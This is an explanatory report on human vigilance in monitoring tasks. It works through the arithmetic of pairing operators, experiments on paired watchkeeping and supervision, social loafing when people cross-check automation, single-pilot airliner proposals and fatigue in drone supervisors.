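Suppose two operators each detect 70 per cent of contacts and either can report. The pair misses a contact only when both operators miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so the pair detects 91 per cent. A third operator would raise this to 97 per cent, a gain of 6 points, compared with 21 points from adding the second.

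*Vigilance and Target Detection* repeats the researcher Craig's recommendation to use several monitors, on the assumption that their misses are probably uncorrelated. This seems optimistic, because some contacts are harder than others for everyone. Suppose every operator detects all of the stronger half of the contacts but only 40 per cent of the fainter half. Each operator detects 70 per cent overall, but a pair detects 82 per cent instead of the 91 per cent expected from uncorrelated misses, because all the misses are among the faint contacts. Two operators who have sat through the same empty hour will probably also lose concentration at similar times.

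If both operators have the same chance p of detecting a contact, the pair's chance is

D = p + p(1 − p)(1 − r)

Here r is the correlation between the two operators' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the operators always miss the same contacts. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the pair detects 80.5 per cent of contacts, and the correlation halves the benefit of the second person.

The second person adds most when p is 0.5, and very little when contacts are obvious or almost impossible to detect. An operator who already catches 95 per cent gains less than 5 points from a partner, even if their misses are independent. A unit can try to reduce r by giving the two people different evidence. One sonar operator could listen while the other watches the plot, or they could start their stints at different times so that one is always fresher.

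### Either may report, or both must agree

When either person may report, the pair also makes more false alarms. If each operator mistakes 2 per cent of clutter for contacts, and their mistakes are independent, the pair reports 3.96 per cent of the clutter (1 − 0.98²), nearly twice the rate for one operator. If both have to agree, the pair reports only 0.04 per cent of the clutter but detects 49 per cent of the contacts. *Entropy and Energy Detection-based Spectrum Sensing over F Composite Fading Channels* (2018) gives the same formulas for radio receivers that pool their decisions about whether a channel is in use.

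The table applies both rules to 10,000 marks on a display, of which 100 are real contacts.

| Who has to report | Contacts detected | False alarms | Share of reports that are real (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator working alone | 70 | 198 | 26 |
| Either of two, independent errors | 91 | 392 | 19 |
| Either of two, errors correlated at 0.5 | 81 | 295 | 21 |
| Both of two, independent errors | 49 | 4 | 93 |
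| Both of two, errors correlated at 0.5 | 60 | 101 | 37 |

Requiring agreement removes almost all false alarms only if the operators make independent mistakes. A wave that looks like a submarine to one operator will often look like one to the other, and then about half of the false alarms remain. The choice between the rules depends on how serious each kind of error would be. The crew of a patrol aircraft that can turn towards a blip to check it should probably let either operator report, while a crew about to fire a weapon has good reason to require agreement.

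*Team Size and Decision Rule in the Performance of Simulated Monitoring Teams* describes a test of both rules in which researchers randomly combined the records of individual monitors into imaginary teams of two to five people. Teams detected the most signals when one response was enough, and made no false alarms when every member had to respond. The members never worked together, so the results separate the effect of pooling responses from any effect of having another person present.

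Operators can also adjust to the rule. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, if an operator in the example became strict enough to halve their false alarms, to 1 per cent of clutter, they would still detect about 60 per cent of contacts. If either of two such operators may report, the pair would make false alarms on about 2 per cent of clutter, the same as one ordinary operator, and detect 84 per cent of contacts.

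If both operators have to agree, each can be much less strict. Each could flag 14 per cent of clutter and 93 per cent of contacts. If their errors were independent, the pair would again raise false alarms on 2 per cent of clutter and detect 87 per cent of contacts. So requiring agreement need not mean missing more contacts, but each operator would have to flag about one clutter mark in seven, which is a lot of work over a rough sea.

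It is less clear whether the two operators should tell each other their decisions. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (2014) proves that, under either rule, knowing a partner's decision does not help. If either operator may report alone, one operator's decision matters only when the other has stayed silent, so each can always decide as if the other has. But the proof covers only people who share their decisions and nothing else. Operators who talk can also share evidence, such as where on the screen something seemed to flicker.

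### Pairs at Fort Bliss

Bergum and Lehr tested pairs with the same ring of lamps they used for their experiments on rest. In Experiment I, 42 trainees watched it for 90 minutes without a break, with 24 signals an hour. Trainees in the first group worked alone. The second group sat in pairs and could talk about anything except the signals, and each person received a separate score. The third group also sat in pairs but could talk about the signals, and each pair received a joint score.

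The pairs with a joint score detected signals at a high rate for the full 90 minutes. People working alone detected significantly fewer in the second half-hour and did not recover. The published analysis implies that the pairs caught about 2.5 more of the 12 signals in each half-hour, a gain of roughly 21 percentage points. The maximum gain under the formula for pairs is 25 points, so this suggests that partners rarely missed the same signals, or that working together made them watch better.

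The estimate is very uncertain, by about 15 points either way. Bergum and Lehr report 14 trainees in each group, which would make seven pairs, but their analysis includes 14 joint scores. Either more people took part than they report, or they counted each pair twice. Double counting would make the result look more certain than it was.

They published no false-alarm figures either. This is a particular problem for pairs, because two people would also score more hits if they pressed the button more freely.

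Trainees who sat together but were scored separately had an average detection rate about 12 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and with 14 people in each group it could easily be due to chance. The detection rate of those who sat together also declined over time.

Experiments II and III repeated this comparison with 20 people in each group. At 24 signals an hour, people in pairs again did somewhat better, but not significantly. At six an hour, neither group had a clear advantage. Having company evidently does not prevent the decline by itself, although it may help a little when signals are frequent.

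### Why partners had similar scores

People who sat together had similar overall scores, with a correlation between partners of 0.709 in Experiment II and 0.773 in Experiment III. Bergum and Lehr ruled out illicit tips about the signals after checking the pattern of responses and listening in at random. They thought that rivalry or conversation might have stimulated both members of a pair. In their journal article, *Vigilance performance as a function of paired monitoring* (1962), they suggested that the amount of conversation might explain the similarity. With only ten pairs in each experiment, the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

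These correlations show that people whose partners had high totals tended to have high totals too. They don't show whether partners missed the same signals, so they are not the r in the formula for pairs. Suppose each person in one pair catches 90 per cent of signals and each person in another catches 50 per cent. The partners' totals match perfectly, but their misses on particular signals can be independent. If they are, the first pair together detects 99 per cent and the second 75 per cent, an average of 87 per cent.

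If the same four people formed two mixed pairs, each pair would detect 95 per cent. A supervisor who knows how well each operator performs should therefore consider pairing a strong operator with a weak one. This assumes that partners do not change each other's performance, which the trainees' results put in doubt. Bergum and Lehr assigned the trainees to groups at random, so the similarity between partners probably developed in the booth. A strong operator might improve a weak partner's performance or be distracted by that partner.

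To measure r, a unit has to plant test contacts and record each person's response separately. If each operator misses a share q of the contacts and both miss the same contact in a share m of cases, then

r = (m − q²) / [q(1 − q)]

For example, if two operators each miss 30 of 100 contacts, and 20 of the contacts they miss are the same, r is about 0.52. The unit should calculate r separately for strong and faint contacts, because mixing them raises r.

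### Conflicting results from teams

*Vigilance and Target Detection* presents the evidence on team monitoring as too mixed for a strong endorsement. It cites five studies in which teams detected signals better than single monitors, including a 1965 study by Wiener. But it also cites Bergum and Lehr's journal article, which found no advantage, and a 1964 study by Ware and colleagues in which teams did worse.

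The disagreement comes partly from what the researchers measured. Bergum and Lehr scored each member of a pair separately, so their study could not show how many signals the two caught between them. Their results are evidence against the idea that people watch better in company, but not against pooling two people's reports. Ware's study is probably the one that SafetyLit, a database of safety research, lists as a test of two-man teams during a 24-hour watch. If so, sleepiness may have affected the teams' results, and it could make partners miss the same signals because both are at their worst in the early morning.

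Later experiments used tasks closer to military work. In *Team Vigilance* (2011), Garcia, Baldwin and colleagues found that teams detected more targets than single operators in a simulated drone-monitoring task. Team members worked harder but reported less distress. Funke and colleagues (2016), an overlapping group, also found more detections and less distress among observers working side by side, but no significant difference in workload. A team that gets credit when either member notices a target should detect more even if neither watches better than they would alone. The lower distress is a separate benefit, and may matter to a unit that has trouble keeping its drone crews.

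In *Team Performance on Monitoring Tasks*, Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1995) had 20 four-person teams each work through two three-hour sessions of a naval command-and-control simulation. The decisions of these larger teams still got worse over time, as individuals' do in other studies. Performance also fell after a critical signal appeared, which is worrying because a crew might meet a second submarine soon after the first.

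These teams had to decide together, so the result does not test the simple rule that either person may report. But it makes Experiment I look less conclusive. Its pairs kept up their detections for 90 minutes on an easy task, and nobody watched the lamps for as long as three hours.

### Visits from an officer

In Experiment XIII, Bergum and Lehr studied a way of using a second person that took less staff time. Twenty trainees watched the lamps for 135 minutes, with 12 signals an hour, knowing that a senior soldier would look in from time to time. A lieutenant colonel visited half of them and a master sergeant visited the other half. Each trainee had about four visits. The visitor pointed out any signal the trainee missed and otherwise said little. Another 20 trainees had no visits.

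Performance declined in both groups, but the supervised trainees did far better throughout. The difference reached 46 per cent in the last period, more than in the experiments on rest. Supervised trainees missed about 36 per cent as many signals as unsupervised ones; the equivalent figure for trainees in pairs was 69 per cent. The visitor's rank made no significant difference, so a unit would not need to use a senior officer.

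An observant trainee could also have learned that a visit meant a signal was coming, because visitors came in only when no signal was due and stayed until at least one had occurred. But four visits would have covered only about four of the 27 signals, too few to explain the whole difference. The records have a small discrepancy here too, because the published analysis includes 30 trainees instead of 40.

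Being judged probably contributed more to the improvement than having mistakes corrected. In Experiment VIII, a lamp showed trainees whether they had caught or missed each signal, but they did not do significantly better than trainees without this feedback. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1969 study by Klinger in which a companion improved a monitor's performance only if the companion could see how well the monitor was doing. *Facilitating Sustained Attention* reports a similar result from 132 observers doing a 24-minute task, where the presence of someone evaluating them had a stronger effect than mere company.

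A supervisor who visits four displays in turn could therefore help four operators, while a second full-time watcher helps only one. But the trainees were beginners on an artificial task, and the visits were new to them. An experienced operator may stop caring about a supervisor who has looked in every half-hour for months.

### Rest and pairing compete for people

Experiment VI compared three groups of 20 trainees. One group worked in pairs, one worked alone with rest breaks, and one had both a partner and breaks. Those with both did best, followed by those with breaks only and then those with a partner only, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

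Experiment XIV tried four combinations over 150 minutes, again with 12 signals an hour. A master sergeant supervised three of the four groups, and pairs received joint scores. The order, from best to worst, was:

1. supervised pairs without breaks
2. supervised pairs with breaks
3. unsupervised pairs with breaks
4. supervised individuals with breaks

All four groups declined slightly, and the differences between them were again not significant. Bergum and Lehr concluded that breaks added little to supervised pairs over this length of time.

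The schedule of breaks helps explain this. Each member of a pair took four ten-minute breaks, at different times so that someone was always watching. Bergum and Lehr say this left only one person at the display for 40 per cent of the session, but eight separate breaks add up to 80 of the 150 minutes, or 53 per cent. Three breaks each would give 40 per cent.

If each person detects 70 per cent of signals and misses are independent, a pair that always watches together detects 91 per cent. With the staggered breaks, those 80 minutes reduce the pair's rate to an estimated 80 per cent. To make up for this, the breaks would have to raise each person's own rate from 70 to about 85 per cent.

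A navy with two operators per section faces the same choice. On a schedule of three hours on and nine off, they can alternate every half-hour or watch together throughout, and either arrangement needs eight operators in total. Suppose a fresh operator detects 75 per cent of signals, and detection falls by a total of 10 points, following the decline that levels off used earlier for stint limits. Operators who alternate average about 70 per cent. Two who watch together average about 66 per cent each, but together they detect 88 per cent if their misses are independent and 77 per cent if r is 0.5. On these figures, alternating is better only if r is above about 0.8.

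If detection falls by 30 points instead of 10, alternating is better once r exceeds about 0.47. Faint signals make this more likely, because they tend to produce both a steep decline and shared misses. The calculation also leaves out the extra false alarms from a pair. For a watch much longer than three hours, a section of three would be better, with two people at the display while the third rests. On the same schedule, this would require 12 people on the roll.

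### Which crews really watch together

In many two-person crews, each person has a separate job. In the crew of the Army's Shadow drone, one person operates the aircraft and another operates its payload (Visser, Cummings and Marquez, 2009, *Shadow TUAV Single Operator Consolidation*). The Predator's pilot and sensor operator divide the work in much the same way. The pilot may glance at the camera picture but mostly looks at something else, so the formula for pairs would greatly overstate the benefit. Only one man in each four-man wartime radar crew searched the screen, so those crews were not double monitoring either.

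Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, argues that the two pilots of an Apache attack helicopter can check each other's judgement when enemy troops are hard to recognise. The value of this check depends on each pilot judging independently. On the bridge of the Helge Ingstad, two officers looked at the same lit object and agreed that it was stationary, so the second officer's opinion added false confidence.

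A sonar operator and a supervisor can work in a way that resembles either of the two decision rules. If the supervisor watches a display continuously and either of them can raise the alarm, the two are double monitoring. If the supervisor looks only after the operator reports something, and must confirm it before the report goes further, both have to agree. The team can then never detect more contacts than the operator alone, and it will detect fewer if the supervisor wrongly rejects some.

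A supervisor who watches continuously should still take the operator's report into account. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) analyses decisions in which the last person to decide has separate evidence and knows the first verdict. That person should accept weaker evidence of a signal if the first verdict was that one is present, and require stronger evidence if it was that there is none. The analysis mainly concerns people advised by a machine, but the same logic applies to a supervisor and an operator. It cites an experiment in which a person and an alerting system did better together than either did alone.

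*Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that US Army doctrine gives tank crew members overlapping fields of search. Only the overlap has more than one person watching it, and enlarging it gives each person more ground to cover. If two people search the whole field, each detects 70 per cent of targets and their misses are independent, together they detect 91 per cent. To do better by taking half the field each, each would have to detect more than 91 per cent of the targets in their own half. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold falls to about 81 per cent. Dividing the field therefore makes most sense when it is too large for one person to search properly, or when both people tend to miss the same targets.

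## Why a second checker often checks less

The estimates for pairs so far have assumed that each person tries as hard with a partner as alone. That assumption becomes doubtful when a reliable machine does the detecting and people only verify its reports.

When sonar equipment classifies contacts automatically, the operator has to open the underlying data to cross-check a classification, which takes time away from other work. If the equipment is nearly always right, almost every check confirms the classification. A diligent partner makes the operator's own checks seem even less necessary. Suppose the equipment makes one mistake in 1,000 classifications and the partner checks 80 per cent of them. If the two people choose what to check independently, the operator has to make 5,000 checks on average to catch one mistake that the partner would have missed.

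Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for reduced individual effort when people share a task and the group gets the credit.

### Relying on the machine

People check less when they have a reliable machine, even if they have no partner. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automatic aid that announced these events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18.

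Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. But they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, although a correlation among 39 people cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

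Skitka then tested whether a human partner would catch these errors. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either count. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a 2000 journal article.

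If two people each miss an average of 1.85 events out of six, and their misses are independent, together they should miss only about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large. But the co-pilots also had sums to do and could respond to an event only through the pilot, so they did not provide a full second watch. Skitka did not record who looked at what, so the result can't show whether partners made less effort or overlooked the same events.

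In a parallel NASA experiment, two-person crews of professional pilots made the same kinds of error. This is probably the study Kathleen Mosier's group published in 2001, which later researchers cite as evidence that teams have no clear advantage. But the experiment did not include pilots flying alone for comparison, so it shows only that a second pilot does not eliminate the errors.

### Counting the checks

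*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured checking directly. Its 36 participants, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They calculated orders for chemicals, changed the coolant in two vessels and supervised an automatic system that controlled the reaction chambers. The system reported the state of one chamber at a time, such as "temperature high", and what it intended to do. To verify a report fully, a participant had to click on two readings. If the participant did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared. There were 144 of these trials.

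One group worked alone. The researchers told the other group that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same system, and that only the team's result would count. Movable walls hid the partners' screens, and the researchers told them not to talk. The workstations were not linked, but the researchers combined the partners' records afterwards to see how much each pair had covered.

| | Person working alone | Each person in a pair | Both partners together |
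|---|---|---|---|
| Trials fully checked, out of 144 | 112 | 85 | 125 |
| Share of trials (per cent) | 78 | 59 | 87 |
| Average per block of 12 trials | 9.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |

The paper describes the individual figures of 112 and 85 as checks "per block", but a block had only 12 trials, so they must be totals for the whole session.

People with a partner checked a quarter fewer trials than people working alone, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. Together, two partners covered 13 more trials than one person working alone, not a significant gain. Two people working independently, each checking 78 per cent of trials, would have covered about 137, a gain of 25. The partners therefore achieved only about half of the expected gain.

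The loss came from each person checking less, not from partners checking the same trials. Two people who each check 59 per cent of trials at random would cover about 120 trials between them, and the pairs covered slightly more than that.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that people ease off when they have a partner, but weak evidence that a pair covers no more than one person. For pairs, the published statistics are compatible with anything from a loss of about six trials to a gain of about 31, so they do not rule out the full gain of 25. The analysis also has as many team scores as team members, which suggests that it counts each pair twice.

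Pairs covered clearly more than individuals for about the first eight minutes, but then lost most of that advantage. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more, perhaps because practice made them quicker, while people with a partner checked slightly less. A partner might add even less during a three-hour watch, but the session lasted only 48 minutes, too short to test this.

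These results seem to conflict with Bergum and Lehr's, in which pairs with a joint score detected more signals than individuals for 90 minutes. But those trainees only had to watch the lamps. In the chemical plant, each skipped check left more time for calculations and valves, and having a partner made it easier to justify skipping one. A monitoring post with several duties is more like the chemical plant.

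### Missed failures and a robot partner

The automatic system in that experiment never failed, so the researchers could not count missed failures. Other experiments by the same Berlin group included failures. Domeinski and colleagues found in 2007 that people who believed they had a partner checked less and were more likely to miss a failure. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found the same with 46 participants. In both studies, people working alone performed so close to the maximum that a pair had little room to do better.

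Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments. People who expected to be evaluated only jointly found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs found no more than a single person did.

The better people are on their own, the less loafing it takes to cancel the benefit of a partner. If one person working alone finds a share p of failures, and partners' misses are independent, a pair does worse than that person once each partner's share falls below

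1 − √(1 − p)

If p, the share of failures a person finds when working alone, is 0.7, each partner's share has to fall to 0.45, a drop of about a third, to cancel the benefit of a second checker. If p is 0.95, a drop of less than a fifth is enough. A 25 per cent drop cancels the benefit only if p is at least 0.89. Cymek's participants therefore either found nearly all the failures when alone or tended to miss the same ones as their partners.

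Loafing can also occur when one person checks after another. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. When the second person could see that the first made hardly any errors, the second gradually checked less and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. A sonar supervisor who reviews an excellent operator's work is in a similar position.

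Their own experiment used an industrial robot arm as the first checker. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults for about 90 minutes. Some worked alone, while others received pictures on which the robot had supposedly marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five. Students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students who worked alone found an average of 4.2.

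Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each picture and spent about the same time on it. The students who worked with the robot seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them. However, the published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. It may also have little to do with teamwork, because students who had seen a red mark on every earlier defect may have learned to look for red marks. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, and their output did not drop when they had a human or robot partner.

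### When extra guards could reduce security

Adding people can even lower reliability, Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was writing about guards at US nuclear sites, where officials had rushed to add more after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Guards may shirk because they expect others to act. A single cause, such as a traitor inside the force, may defeat all of them at once. Managers may also take more risks because they feel well protected.

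Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 per cent effective alone. Each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero when there are six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount each time. If each additional guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, it never reaches zero. The table shows the percentage chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, if their failures are independent. It also includes a milder loss of 5 per cent, which Bunn also considered.

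| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15 per cent | Each loses 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 84 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 | 83 | 90 | 97 |
| 4 | 76 | 92 | 98 |
| 5 | 56 | 92 | 99 |
| 6 | 0 | 91 | 99 |

The second guard helps in every column, and even on Sagan's figures, a force does worse than a single guard only when it has five or more guards. Cymek and colleagues' participants eased off by 19 percentage points when they gained a partner, more than Sagan assumed, but the experiment did not include a third or fourth person.

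Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes as they did alone. A third person may still be useful. If each person's miss rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent but their misses remain independent, all three will miss the same signal less than 1 per cent of the time.

Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on how strongly guards affect each other, and that a larger force might make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, but they will probably stay and fight if they think they can win. This effect matters less at a sonar display. Bunn also warned that guards may be overtired if a site fills the extra posts by making its existing force work longer hours. A ship that gets its second checker by moving from four watch sections to two would have the same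 problem.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's argument on a computer and found that shirking made a larger force inefficient, while shared failures could make it worse than a smaller one. Two operators at a monitoring post could share a failure in this way if they rely on the same faulty display, even if neither shirks.

### Would trained crews do the same?

The students in these experiments had little training and little at stake. Cymek and colleagues paid theirs 15 euros or gave them course credits, whereas a submariner who misses an enemy contact may die. The partners in the chemical plant could not talk, so they could not agree on who would check what, or notice that the other person had stopped. There may well be less loafing on a real watch. But people in a laboratory usually assume that researchers are observing them, which should discourage loafing,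 so there could also be more of it at sea.

A little evidence comes from professionals. Berman and Dismukes (2010) report in *Designing a Better Error Trap* that observations of airline crews showed checklists and monitoring to be less effective than people generally assume. They give the example of a pilot who has scanned the same panel many times and replies "Set" after a quick glance. Training evidently does not guarantee a careful check, but the cause could be habit rather than loafing. Susan Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* quotes Cymek as saying that radiologists slack off when they know a colleague has already checked a mammogram. This interview remark is weaker evidence than a published measurement.

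Letting partners talk may not solve the problem. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

### Keeping both people checking

Keeping individual records has the best evidence behind it. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, a third group had partners but expected the researchers to track each person's performance and report it back, which reduced the loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and pairs then did better than single people. If the same happened in the chemical plant, pairs would cover about 137 trials instead of 125.

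These participants expected feedback only once, after a short session. Expecting feedback might have less effect over months of routine watches, as might a supervisor's visits. Telling people they are accountable may not be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly affect their performance with cockpit automation. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not it was imposed on them, double-checked more and made fewer errors, perhaps because they were more conscientious to begin with.

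The students who worked after the robot would have looked fine in a log of which parts of the picture each student uncovered. A unit would do better to plant false machine reports and contacts that the machine misses, and record who catches them.

Hiding the first person's verdict gives the second less reason to assume that the work is already done. McMullan and colleagues' result supports this, but everyone in their experiment worked in pairs, so the result cannot show that either method is better than a single checker. A sonar operator and supervisor could each record a judgement before they compare answers. This takes longer than having the supervisor glance at the operator's answer, so it suits decisions that can wait a minute.

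The two people could instead divide the reports, so that nobody else would make up for a skipped check. *Lean back or lean in?* cites research showing that people loaf more when their contributions duplicate those of others. But dividing the reports leaves each one with a single checker. If both people checked 78 per cent of their half, they would cover 112 of the 144 trials, fewer than the 125 that the loafing pairs covered. Dividing the reports would increase coverage only if it raised each person's rate above 87 per cent. That seems possible for busy operators, because each would have half as many reports to check, but none of these experiments tested it.

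In Skitka's experiment with pairs, neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" with each one significantly reduced their errors. Crews taught about people's tendency to rely too much on machines followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with ordinary training. But they missed about as many unannounced events, when there was no instruction to prompt a check.

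### An airliner with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot of a long-haul airliner fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using earlier research, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments.

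They concluded that nobody can currently show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, partly because of the loss of cross-checking. An aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technical or procedural substitute for a second pilot's checks in general. In one experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport. The crew discovered and corrected it only after the other pilot returned.

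The second pilot also notices when something is wrong with the first. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation study in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and judge that existing sensors are less accurate than a human colleague. A sleeping pilot cannot take over immediately, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the plan Rutten and colleagues tested kept one pilot away for 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average.

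Some of the simulator results were more favourable to the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting when it started, and lone pilots found their workload comfortable but were bored. But one of the experiments had few participants, and the manufacturers had not given details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. The study therefore does not settle whether a better-equipped cockpit could make the proposal safe enough.

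EASA reached the same conclusion, but only for current cockpit designs. It plans to focus first on developing and evaluating new cockpit technology in flights with two pilots.

The loafing experiments counted only checks and failures detected, so they leave out much of what a second pilot or a second person at a sonar display does. For example, a second person who rarely checks the sonar data could still notice that the operator has fallen asleep.

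## Time on watch when one person supervises many vehicles

The limits on time at the display are based mostly on people who watched one screen for one kind of signal. Armed forces now want one person to oversee several drones or robots, partly to reduce staffing, so a second checker for each vehicle is even less likely. In this work, which engineers call *supervisory control*, the vehicles act by themselves and the person steps in when needed.

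### What the supervisor does

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, simulated the job of supervising four unmanned vehicles as they search a map for targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. Software plans the routes and occasionally proposes a new schedule, which the operator compares with the current one and then accepts or changes. The operator also marks areas to search, labels each new target as hostile, friendly or unknown, approves missile launches and answers typed messages. The rest of the time, the operator waits while symbols move slowly across the map.

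In a busier simulation at the University of Central Florida, also with four vehicles, the operator had nearly two tasks to do every minute. The table lists the tasks for a two-hour session.

| Job | Times in two hours | Seconds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Count the green diamonds in an image | 60 | 30 |
| Approve or refuse a strike on marked tanks | 60 | 20 |
| Click on an unidentified aircraft | 48 | 10 |
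| Check a pair of digits against two rules | 16 | 10 |
| Respond to a radio message with the right call sign | 16 | 15 |
| Click on a warning light | 16 | 15 |
| Answer a typed question | 8 | not stated |

A radar operator watches one display for one kind of mark, while a supervisor divides attention between a map, a queue of images, a message window and warning lights, each with its own rule. The supervisor can miss something obvious in one window while looking at another. Switching jobs may give some relief, as alternating between watching and listening did for Gruber's schoolboys, but most of the jobs in the table use the eyes.

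A supervisor's work comes in bursts, unlike radar work, which is fairly steady because the sea constantly returns clutter. Suppose all four drones reach their targets together and each strike decision takes eight seconds. The operator can make only two decisions in the 20 seconds allowed, so the other two expire, even if the operator was idle for the previous minute.

The supervisor also has more to remember than a radar operator, including what each vehicle has already searched and why the plan was last changed. This slows handovers, which is a reason for longer stints. Whether longer stints are safe depends on how quickly a supervisor's performance declines.

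### Two hours with four drones

The Florida researchers tested 131 psychology students, none of them trained drone operators. For the two image jobs, software recommended an answer and the student had to accept or change it. The recommendations were right 86.7 per cent of the time for 67 students and 60 per cent of the time for the other 64. The diamonds were easy to recognise, but the strike decisions were harder because enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in proportions and gun length.

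With the less reliable software, accuracy on strike decisions held up for about 45 minutes and then declined for an hour. Between 90 and 105 minutes, it was about two standard deviations below its starting level, a very large drop. With the more reliable software, accuracy on these decisions had a smaller dip between 60 and 90 minutes. Accuracy at counting diamonds went up and down during the first hour but had no lasting decline in the second.

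All the students returned to about their starting level on strike decisions in the last 15 minutes. They could see the drones nearing the end of their routes and probably made a final effort, as some of the trainees at Fort Bliss did when they knew a session was almost over. A supervisor on a real watch would also know when relief was coming, but might have to work many more hours first.

The timing of the decline is less certain than it looks, because each quarter-hour included only seven to nine images of each kind, and some may have had harder images than others. Both groups got worse at counting diamonds in the second and fourth quarter-hours and then recovered, and both had a similar dip on strike decisions in the sixth. The seventh quarter-hour is better evidence of a real decline, since only the group with unreliable software did very badly in it, but the software's error rate also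 varied a little between quarter-hours.

The students accepted fewer of the software's strike recommendations as the session went on, particularly when the software was unreliable. The researchers had expected them to accept more, because they thought tired people would rely more on a machine. At first the students accepted more recommendations than the software's accuracy justified, and by the end they accepted too few. With the better software, a tired student could have got 86.7 per cent of the decisions right by accepting every recommendation.

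The researchers suggest that tired students stopped weighing the software's advice because doing so had become one more task. The students overruled the software more often without becoming more accurate, whereas people in the experiments on loafing skipped checks and trusted the machine. A unit that logs how often its supervisors reject a recommendation should therefore not take a rising number as a sign of careful checking.

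After about 45 minutes, the students also let more images expire without opening them. They rated their workload at about 36 out of 100, and their energy and motivation dropped sharply during the session. Performance can evidently decline in a varied job that people find fairly easy. Personality tests did not predict who would do badly, but students who felt distressed at the end had left more images unopened.

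### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Hart made the job much quieter, to imitate drone missions that last 8 to 12 hours. Thirty-nine people took part in groups of three, each running a separate mission for four hours, and 30 produced usable data. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets, and one became available to find at the start of each hour. The software proposed a new schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Participants had snacks, magazines, their phones and a second screen with internet access, and they could talk to each other.

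The mission required operators to act for an average of 1.87 per cent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were busy for 11.4 per cent, or 27 minutes, because they added searches and changed schedules without being asked. This total did not differ significantly between the three groups, even though some were prompted three times as often as others, which suggests that people make work for themselves when they have too little.

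Video recordings showed that participants gave the mission their full attention for 34 per cent of the time and watched it while doing something else for 22 per cent. They were distracted for the remaining 44 per cent, or about an hour and three-quarters, most often by reading, using their phones or browsing the internet. Individual participants were distracted for between 7 and 79 per cent of the session.

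Full attention, measured by where people looked, declined from hour to hour. Only one new target appeared each hour, which was too few to show how a person's detection rate changed. People who paid more attention tended to do better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and could be due to chance.

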